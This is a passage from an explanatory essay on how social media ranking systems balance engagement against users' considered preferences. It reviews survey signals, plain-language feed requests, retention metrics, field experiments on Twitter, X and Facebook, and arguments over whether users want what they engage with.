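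When a user's wants conflict, the choice of anchor determines which want counts as value. The late scroller won't tap "See less often" while she is trying to win an argument, so her replies will look like strong evidence that she values the argument. If the designer instead used her opinion at breakfast as the anchor, the same replies might count as evidence that she doesn't. Milli and colleagues intend designers to make this choice openly. They warn against using likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

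### Asking about single items

A service has to ask for a user's considered opinion before using it as an anchor or as a signal in its own right. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou does this. A small panel at the bottom of the screen shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" while the video plays.

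Surveys interrupt people, so Kuaishou shows this one on only about 0.5 percent of video views. Viewers answer fewer than 2 percent of the surveys they see, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. Such scarce answers would have almost no effect if engineers simply mixed them with the behavioural data, so Li and colleagues gave them their own part of the ranking model.

Surveys have an advantage over buttons because the service can pick viewers at random instead of waiting for annoyed ones to come forward. But the service also decides when to ask, and that affects which preference it records. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it never asks about videos that people skip immediately. It also asks during the session, when the viewer is still in the mood that made her watch.

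A service can also wait before asking users what they thought. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes "We Met", a feature of the dating app Hinge that asks users how their dates went. A video service could ask in the morning about the previous night's viewing, and the answers would come closer to a reflective preference. But viewers would probably have forgotten most of the clips, so the service might have to ask about the whole session, and that answer would be hard to turn into a score for one video.

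Li and colleagues validated their survey by comparing it with behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they said satisfied them and less than usual with videos they said didn't, which suggests they weren't answering at random. But a survey that always agreed with behaviour would be redundant, so the most useful answers for our purpose are the ones that disagree with it, such as "dissatisfied" from someone who watched to the end.

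### Predicting answers for everyone

One survey answer per 10,000 views is too few to rank a feed, so services that use surveys in ranking train a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop did this. The practice is probably less common among smaller services, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls surveys "far from pervasive" as ranking signals.

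The most detailed company account is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Some people answer more readily than others, so the company weights the answers. If heavy users respond twice as often as light users, counting each light user's answer twice restores the balance. Weighting can correct only for differences the company can see. If people who are unhappy with their evening ignore surveys more often than contented people of the same age and habits, the weighted answers will still be too favourable.

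Meta then reduces each answer to yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. In the final ranking score, a high prediction modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it. Facebook also uses the predictions earlier, when it selects which videos to rank.

Social Media Today reported that the surveys had raised the system's alignment with users' true interests from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but those figures measure different things. The first is the precision of Facebook's earlier rule: of the videos it labelled as matching a user's interests, users agreed about 48.3 percent. The second is the new model's accuracy, the share of all its labels, positive and negative, that were right. Precision rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent, and accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent.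 Both measure how well the company can guess survey answers, not the share of videos in people's feeds that match their interests.

Meta measured the effect on feeds in an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also counts improved retention as a success. Users got videos that they rated higher, and Meta lost no engagement or retention by providing them. But a team that launches only changes that raise both engagement and ratings will never serve a preference that conflicts with engagement. The survey was also unlikely to reveal such a preference because it asked about interests, and a person can be very interested in the videos that keep her awake.

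How much a predicted answer changes a feed depends on its weight and on how accurate the prediction is. In the example of the four posts, suppose the service adds s × (predicted chance that the user calls the post worth her time) to the ranking score and keeps the weight on replies at 1. The repair guide then scores 0.77 + 0.80s and the compilation 1.105 + 0.35s, so the guide comes first once s exceeds about 0.75.

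That assumes perfect predictions. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. Weak models tend to predict something near the average for every post. If the predicted differences between posts were only a fifth of the true ones, the guide would get 0.48 and the compilation 0.39, and s would have to be about 3.7. A weight that high also gives the model's mistakes a large effect on how posts rank.

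Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, deal with this in *Retentive Relevance* by adjusting a video's score only when the predicted chance of a favourable answer is high or low. They add a fixed boost if the chance p is above 0.76, and subtract β × (0.38 − p) if it is below 0.38, where β sets the size of the penalty. This prevents a weak model from reshuffling the whole feed, but a video that most people are lukewarm about gets no penalty.

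### How the wording picks a preference

Suppose a survey asks the late scroller about the compilation at midnight. She answers that it matches her interests a lot, that it was barely worth her time, that she will very likely come back for more like it, and that it wasn't good for her because she has to get up at seven. A designer who picks one of these questions also picks a preference, and a good predictive model will then apply that choice to millions of people.

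Bakhshi and colleagues compared three question wordings on a large social media platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries, sending each question separately. Answers to the three questions were related but far from identical. They then tested whether a person's answer helped predict if she would return the next day, beyond what they could predict from her behaviour alone.

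| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "How likely or unlikely are you to return … to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning improved the predictions, and the researchers built their ranking signal on it. That makes sense if the goal is retention. But the question asks a person with conflicting preferences to predict what she will do, and if she is hooked, she should truthfully answer "very likely". The question about her time is closer to her system 2 preferences, but a company that chose questions by how well they predict return visits would drop it.

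Smaller changes in wording matter too. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. The answer options also affect the results, since most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it may not separate good videos from excellent ones, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

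Designers can also choose a survey question because of the answers it will produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. They cite former Facebook employees who said that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If they are right, the survey was partly a way to present the company's judgement as the users' own, though reducing misinformation may well be a good aim. A designer can guard against this by writing down which preference she wants to measure before she sees how any wording performs.

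### Requests in plain language

A text box lets users raise preferences that the company's buttons and surveys don't ask about. In its October 2026 update, Facebook let people add or remove topics in the list of interests it has inferred, or tell a chatbot in their own words what they want to see. According to Hutchinson, this works in both the main feed and Reels, and recommendations change immediately.

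A request can enter the ranking score like any other signal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, use

score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

A large language model could judge the fit, but it would have to process every item again for each request, and a platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead had language models make 220,000 such judgements in advance, then trained a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model turns each item into a list of numbers before any request arrives. It then has to run only once per request, to produce a similar list that is compared with the items' lists. This takes little enough computation to use when selecting candidates as well as when ranking them.

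They tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, who each spent eight minutes looking for films with it and eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They marked a similar share of films as interesting either way (16 and 14 percent), so the requests didn't reduce engagement. But most participants were film enthusiasts on a deliberate search, and the researchers had given requests nearly all of the weight. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the method would work for someone who has asked for calm content but is drawn to a gripping quarrel at midnight.

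The weight w still determines which preference wins. The platform normally sets it, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set it themselves. How long a request applies also matters. It might apply for one evening, permanently, or only under a condition, as in Carroll and colleagues' example "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". A conditional request lets the late scroller decide in the morning what she will see at midnight. She could still cancel it at midnight, unless changes take effect the next day, as they did in the time-limit app that Allcott and colleagues tested.

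Many people also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed of posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. A language model then interviewed some participants about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which qualities made a post welcome or unwelcome. Someone who had asked for "funny posts" might have to decide how much sarcasm to accept. The others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone.

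Of the people interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the earlier feed, and 23 percent were neutral. People who revised their descriptions on their own split almost evenly between their two feeds, so the improvement probably came from the interview, not just from a second attempt. The study compares two stated preferences, one more developed than the other. It doesn't show that people would choose either feed over one ranked by engagement, or that they would still want either feed after a month.

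Even a well-described preference can lose its influence because the ranking keeps learning from the user's behaviour. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that tries to prevent this. A YouTube Shorts user can, for example, ask to see more science facts and avoid video games. While she scrolls, the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits her request, or suggests a new request based on her recent activity. It also simulates viewing in the background so that YouTube's algorithm will learn the preference, and it adds and removes videos directly. A designer at YouTube could change the ranking score instead of simulating behaviour.

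In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that waited for them to take the initiative. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 percent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 percent with the other version. Compass users refined their requests 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. At the 2024 workshop, some experts had hoped that language models would make controls more popular, while others doubted that users who ignore a button would write whole sentences. The comparison group's behaviour supports the doubters, but the Compass group's behaviour suggests that people will refine their requests if the service takes some of the initiative.

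The researchers call their results suggestive, which seems right for 15 people from one university. The comparison group's feeds also started from a much lower level and improved faster, so the final gap may overstate the benefit. Participants mostly made requests about topics and rarely about pace or compulsive use. A feed full of science facts may fit the late scroller's interests much better and still keep her up until midnight. Barua and colleagues quote one participant as saying that Compass "still gives you that nice dopamine rush of finding something good".

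A request can also keep affecting a feed after the user no longer needs it, because people's responses to it become training data, as happened with the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied. If the late scroller asks for calm videos during one stressful week and watches them to the end, the service might keep serving them for a month. A designer who offers temporary requests should check what happens to feeds after the requests expire.

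### Whether people come back over the long run

Many companies already have a target beyond clicks and watch time. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, which they measure with figures such as the number of daily users, and they would sacrifice a good deal of engagement to raise it. Return visits also reflect users' system 2 preferences more closely than any other behavioural signal.

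Since a company can't credit a return visit to a single post, it uses retention to choose the weights on other signals. Each set of weights needs a large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few. It could also search its existing records for signals that correlate with loyalty, but people who write long comments, for example, may be loyal for other reasons. Workshop participants agreed that acts that take effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, usually predict retention better than quick ones.

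Retention can also take a long time to change. Facebook once removed some of the ranking terms that demote low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a team that stopped the test after a month would have wrongly concluded that users liked clickbait.

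For this reason, companies look for short-term proxies for retention, now including survey predictions. In 2024, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the group knew of no clear public evidence. Bakhshi and colleagues have since published some. When they added predicted answers to the question about returning, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent over 14 days, with a margin of error of 0.026, and "Not interested" taps fell by 2.6 percent. This tiny gain in visits suggests that a company can add at least this survey signal without driving people away. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks is too short to establish a longer-run benefit to users. The public evidence is also limited because both results on retention come from Meta.

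Even perfect retention data would not resolve the late scroller's conflict, because her habitual visits count as successes. A long-run metric can also count a real success as a failure. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", since a user who finds a lasting relationship no longer needs it. Someone who opens a video site only to learn how to fix a dripping tap should also leave once it is fixed. For such uses, a designer has to ask the person what she came for and whether she got it.

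## How to test which preference a ranking serves

After changing a weight or adding a signal, a designer still has to check whether the new ranking serves the intended preference. Companies usually run an A/B test and judge it on engagement, which can't show which preference the ranking serves. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, both the moreish feed and the absorbing feed would pass such a test because both lengthen sessions.

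Random assignment shows that the change caused the extra minutes, and a bigger sample measures them more precisely, but neither shows whether users are glad of them. A short test can also end before users have adjusted to a changed algorithm, which takes about three months according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Some effects may take even longer, such as the drop in activity after Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for some users.

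### What a sound test compares

A sound test compares at least two rankings of the same supply of posts. Otherwise one feed might do better only because it had better posts to choose from.

In the first part of the test, each participant rates the top posts from both rankings, mixed in random order, without knowing which ranking each post came from. Because each person rates posts from both, it doesn't matter that some people give higher ratings than others. In the second part, the designer randomly assigns each person to use one of the rankings for several months. She records what they do, and asks them the next morning and again some weeks later whether they are glad they did it. She has to include everyone she assigned, even people who stop using the service, because otherwise a ranking that drives unhappy users away will seem to have made its users happier.

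The test may need a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, a designer needs roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically vary. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.03 requires nearly 18,000. Small experiments therefore often find nothing even when a ranking has an effect.

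A ranking can also go wrong in several ways that call for different remedies. The late scroller may read a quarrel about the bus lane to the end and wish the next day that she hadn't, which is a preference conflict. The service may predict badly and show her quarrels about a city she has never visited, which she neither reads nor wants. Or the ranking may serve her but harm someone else, as when she enjoys the bus-lane quarrel and is still glad of it a month later, while the neighbour it mocks is miserable.

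The results of a comparison between the current ranking and a rival can help to tell these apart:

| Under the rival ranking | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| People use the service less and later rate it higher | The current ranking exploits a preference conflict |
| People use the service more and later rate it higher | The current ranking predicts badly |
| People use the service less and later rate it lower | The rival predicts badly |
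| Use and ratings barely change, but other people are better off | The current ranking harms others |

When people spend less time on a site and like it better, their preferences don't always conflict. They may have found what they needed sooner, such as how to fix a tap. To rule this out, the designer can ask whether people had been staying longer than they meant to.

Averages can also suggest a conflict that no individual has. Suppose the current ranking leads half of a service's users to watch 30 more minutes a day, and they are happy about it. It shows the other half posts they dislike, but they spend as long on the site as before. On average, use is up by 15 minutes and ratings are down, but nobody who watches more values it less. The designer therefore has to match each person's behaviour with their own answers.

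### The audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and five colleagues ran something close to the first part of this test, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared on both lists.

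Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported whether it attacked the opposing side and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. People could take part up to four times, and 1,730 completed surveys passed the attention checks.

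To measure the effect of the ranking, the researchers averaged each person's answers for each list, took the difference, and averaged the differences across people. The audit's supplement gives these averages:

| | Chronological list | Engagement list |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets attacking the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Average rating of all tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Average rating of political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 |

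Tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. The tweets made them feel worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own. The researchers got similar results when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' content in place of the readers.

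The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry with the engagement ranking, since platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the results didn't support. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The ratings partly support the defence that users want what they engage with. Users liked the engagement list slightly better overall, and even its political tweets had a positive average rating. But they wanted those political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the ones on the chronological list. A team that looked only at the average for all tweets would have missed this difference.

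In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Together, these results suggest that the engagement ranking served revealed preferences at the expense of stated ones on politics. They don't show that the two conflicted within each person, because the figures for time come from other users and cover the whole feed, and the audit didn't record whether its participants read or replied to the tweets they rated poorly. Participants also gave their ratings on the spot, so the audit can't show what they regretted the next day.

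Bad prediction may account for some of the gap. The engagement ranking mixes in tweets from strangers, whose politics may be harder to match to a user's taste than those of accounts she follows. But if bad prediction were the only cause, users would probably have rated all of the ranking's tweets lower, not just the political ones. The emphasis on anger also doesn't seem limited to this sample. A separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), found that the platform amplified emotional and toxic tweets. That finding alone wouldn't show that the ranking went against users' wishes, because they might have preferred the more emotional tweets.

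### What happened when readers' answers set the order

Milli and her colleagues also used the answers to build a third list. They sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement list, this stated-preference list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer attacks on the opposing side.

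Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because each person reported in one sitting both how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, and people seldom ask for more of what upsets them. Nobody used the new list as a feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have kept using it or been glad of it later.

A drawback of the list was that it was less hostile than the engagement list almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common on both lists. The two lists didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

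Here, serving a user's stated preference may harm others. A reader can enjoy an attack on the other party and sincerely say that she wants more like it, so even carefully collected ratings won't reveal a problem. In the earlier audit of Facebook, by contrast, users' answers showed less racial bias than the feed did. Favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than favouring one's own race, so a designer can't assume that more considered answers will always make a feed more tolerant.

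When a person had given several tweets the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so a designer can favour other people's interests quite often without overriding anything the user has said.

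The drawback might be smaller with a larger supply of tweets. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the twenty tweets, about half of them selected by the engagement ranking, may have included few. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general.

### Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones

A chronological feed seems an obvious comparison for a live test because no model ranks the posts. Academics working with Meta used one in a three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that consenting users moved to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

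*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of uncivil content in their Facebook feeds fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. People saw less content from politically like-minded sources (48.1 percent instead of 53.7) and from sources on the other side (18.7 percent instead of 20.7). The researchers found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Since the margin of error for polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations, they could have missed a small effect.

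The drop in time on the platforms is hard to interpret. The ranking may have been exploiting people's impulses, and the chronological feed let them leave when they wanted to, or the chronological feed may just have been worse. A comment published by Tech Policy Press argues for the second explanation. People join groups and follow pages assuming that Facebook will filter the posts, so a chronological feed can bury them in posts they never expected to see, especially from accounts that post constantly.

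Iyer reports that participants with chronological feeds spent 36 percent more time on TikTok (about two extra hours over the whole study) and 20 percent more on YouTube (about six). Some of them had evidently gone looking for another feed, which may have been because they missed the ranking or because they had a strong scrolling habit. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask whether people were glad to have spent less time on Facebook, and how they felt about the time they spent elsewhere.

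Removing one part of a ranking gives a clearer comparison than removing the whole ranking. In a related experiment that Iyer describes, researchers withheld reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. The control group used Facebook 73 percent more than the average American user, and people without reshares used it 64 percent more, so losing reshares cut their time by about 5 percent. They didn't significantly increase their use of other platforms, and their polarization didn't change detectably. A designer can learn from a result like this which part of the ranking produced the extra time, but she would still need ratings to learn whether users valued it.

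### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Turning a ranking off may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the random assignment meant that some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they already had.

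Switching the algorithmic feed on raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82 percent of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithmic feed off lowered engagement by a statistically insignificant 0.06 standard deviations. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being or on affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

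Political opinions showed a similar asymmetry. People who switched the algorithm on moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, while people who switched it off didn't move detectably in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't.

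If a user has relied on an algorithm for years, a chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a feed without one. The same problem affects the 2020 experiments and the Twitter audit, because earlier rankings had influenced whom their participants followed. A designer can reduce this problem by including new users in her test, but she should be careful about comparing them with long-standing users. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and used X more for news, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these people may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

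The experiment doesn't show whether X's algorithm exploited a preference conflict. Engagement rose without a detectable gain in well-being, as might happen if people had spent the extra time on posts they didn't value. But a question about life satisfaction is too broad to show whether a feed got somewhat better or worse. The researchers would have needed to ask people about the posts they saw or the time they spent. The shift in opinion isn't evidence of a conflict either, because a person can change her mind about a policy and be content with both the change and the feed that prompted it.

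### Re-ranking live feeds

Researchers can now use browser extensions to re-rank a live feed without the platform's help, so they can keep the algorithm's useful predictions and change only how one kind of content is ranked. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 election campaign. They describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published it in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

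The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers changed the feeds only for the last seven. In one trial with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some of them. In a parallel trial with 529 people, it added more such posts. In short surveys in the feed, people rated how they felt at that moment on scales from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer flagged posts reported 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness than the control group. Among people who saw more, anger and sadness rose by similar amounts. Calm and excitement didn't change significantly in either trial. The effects on mood had disappeared by the final survey, but people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees colder.

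Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, daily sessions, or the rates at which people liked and reshared posts. If that is right, X could have spared its users some anger while losing almost no engagement. But with around 360 people in each half of the larger trial, the formula above implies that they could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. They also told participants to use X every day, so the number of sessions is a poor guide to whether people would otherwise have returned more or less often.

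The in-feed surveys work well for recording reactions that people forget by the end of the week, but they don't show which posts people wanted. Someone may value a post about an injustice because it makes her angry, so less anger doesn't prove that a feed serves her better. The researchers would have had to ask separately whether people wanted the posts they saw.

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer experiment, which covered Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives:

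- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Another replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average members of both parties to value.
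- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

They analyzed data from 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Across all five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, an effect so small that the 2020 experiments could easily have missed it. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

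The result for X is surprising, because we might expect any change to a ranking built for engagement to reduce the time people spend. Stray and colleagues conclude that at least some platforms could do more good for society without giving up engagement. X's ranking may have predicted people's interests badly, or the company may have been aiming at something other than time on a desktop computer, the only place the extension worked.

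People rated their own experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions about the previous two weeks, mainly because of the extra news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why these had that effect, but suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the extension may have removed posts people cared about. The alternative that moved outrage down and constructive posts up reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in reported experience.

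A team at X would probably have been pleased with these changes whether it judged them on time spent or on polarization, but neither measure shows whether the new feeds served users' own preferences. Feeling warmer towards the other party mainly benefits other people, and some users may not want to feel warmer. The index of experience comes closer to measuring what users wanted, but it is an average across the three platforms, so we can't tell whether the people who spent longer on X were the ones whose experience got worse. Six months was probably long enough for people to adjust to the new feeds, but the extension didn't change the feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, and it couldn't change what other people posted. If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, people might write fewer outraged posts, and the effects could be larger.

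### Warning signs

A designer who can't run the full test can still look for signs that a metric is serving the wrong preference:

- Users rate one kind of post lower than they would in a simpler feed, even though the average for all posts looks healthy. In the Twitter audit, this happened with political tweets.
- People feel better while scrolling when the service shows less of something, and their use barely changes. Piccardi and colleagues found this pattern with hostile political posts on X, though their trial could have missed a modest drop in use.
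- Use rises while people describe their experience as worse. Stray and colleagues' alternatives increased time on X and slightly lowered the index of experience across the three platforms.
- A ranking makes people use the service more, but nothing else they report gets better. When Gauthier and colleagues had people switch X's algorithm on, engagement rose and well-being didn't. This is a reason to ask more specific questions about the feed.
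- People who lose the ranking spend more time on similar feeds elsewhere, as participants in the 2020 experiment did on TikTok and YouTube. Their earlier hours may have owed more to a habit of scrolling than to anything they valued about that particular service.

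## How to judge the claim that users want what they engage with

A designer who raises one of these warning signs may hear from colleagues that nothing is wrong, because people keep choosing the feed. This is the "users want it" defence, and it rests on three premises:

1. People engage freely.
2. What people engage with shows what they want.
3. Giving people what they want requires no value judgement.

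Even if all three premises are true, they show that a service ranking by engagement makes no value judgement only if "want" means the same thing in the second and third. Suppose a man asks a bartender at seven o'clock not to serve him a third drink, then orders one at nine. The order is good evidence that he wants the drink, but serving it means putting the order ahead of his earlier request.

### The defence as companies make it

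*You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021) gives one of the fullest public versions of this claim. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, wrote it to answer critics who portray users as manipulated by a machine. In the full essay, which the business site SmartCompany reprinted, he compares a feed to a dinner that a couple makes together. One partner buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. In the same way, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and Facebook's algorithms rank the resulting posts, with no editor picking one front page for everyone.

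Clegg adds that the goal is to show people what they find meaningful, "not to keep you glued to your smartphone". Facebook demotes clickbait, asks people in surveys which posts were worth their time, and in 2018 accepted a drop in viewing time. He also notes that messaging apps, which don't rank anything, carry polarising content too. He concludes that people can generally be trusted to know what is best for them.

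Meta's executives defended a similar view under oath in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict children. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the company used to set goals for time spent but now focuses on utility. His "basic assumption" was that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. He also asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience (WYSU, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). A week earlier, Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, had testified that decisions that make money but harm people's well-being are "not good for the company, over the long run" (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*,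 2026).

This version is harder to dismiss than the claim that users want everything they click on, because it also rests on surveys, users' own choices and whether people come back. Both witnesses had a legal interest in defending the company, and the trial concerned children. But the reasoning would apply to adults too, and it should be tested on its merits.

### Whether people engage freely

Users mostly do want what they engage with, in the everyday sense. Nobody makes a person who scrolls late at night pick up her phone, and she is physically able to put it down. Mosseri told the jury that he doesn't believe people can be clinically addicted to social media. A designer needn't settle that question, because a person can lack an important kind of freedom without being ill.

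In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, but takes the drug anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. Both take the drug because they want it, and a log of what they took would look the same. But Frankfurt argued that the first man lacks freedom of the will, because the desire that moves him isn't the one he wants to be moved by.

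Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting to take it. Similarly, the late scroller might say in a survey that she would like to be someone who enjoys calm posts, but still not want a feed of them tonight. To learn whether she is like the unwilling addict, a designer would have to ask which of her interests she wants her feed to be based on.

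A user's freedom also depends on her options. Clegg's dinner analogy, in which the user buys the ingredients and the algorithm cooks, fits a feed of posts from accounts she chose to follow. It fits a feed of recommended clips from strangers less well, because the platform also picks most of the ingredients. A response to Clegg in Tech Policy Press calls his picture of free, informed people "the myth of the empowered user". Other people can also narrow her options. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, for example, stayed on TikTok partly because everyone else did.

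The first premise is therefore true of most users if it means only that nobody forces them. But the unwilling addict and the student who wishes TikTok didn't exist are also free in that sense, so we can't infer from this freedom that people are content with what they do.

### Whether engagement shows what people want

The second premise resembles an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, in "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour". Economists had explained purchases by utility, a quantity in people's heads that nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. His main condition was that someone who buys A when she could have afforded B will not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Later economists showed that a shopper who meets a stricter version of this condition behaves as if she had a single consistent ranking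 of everything she could buy.

The method includes a test of consistency, which people with conflicting preferences can fail. Suppose the late scroller sets a lock at ten o'clock, choosing sleep over clips, and cancels it at half past ten, choosing clips over sleep. Both options were open to her each time. Many of Allcott and colleagues' participants did something similar when they set time limits and then snoozed them. Applied strictly, Samuelson's condition implies that these choices don't reveal a single preference. A company that infers wants from clicks makes Samuelson's inference without checking whether the choices are consistent.

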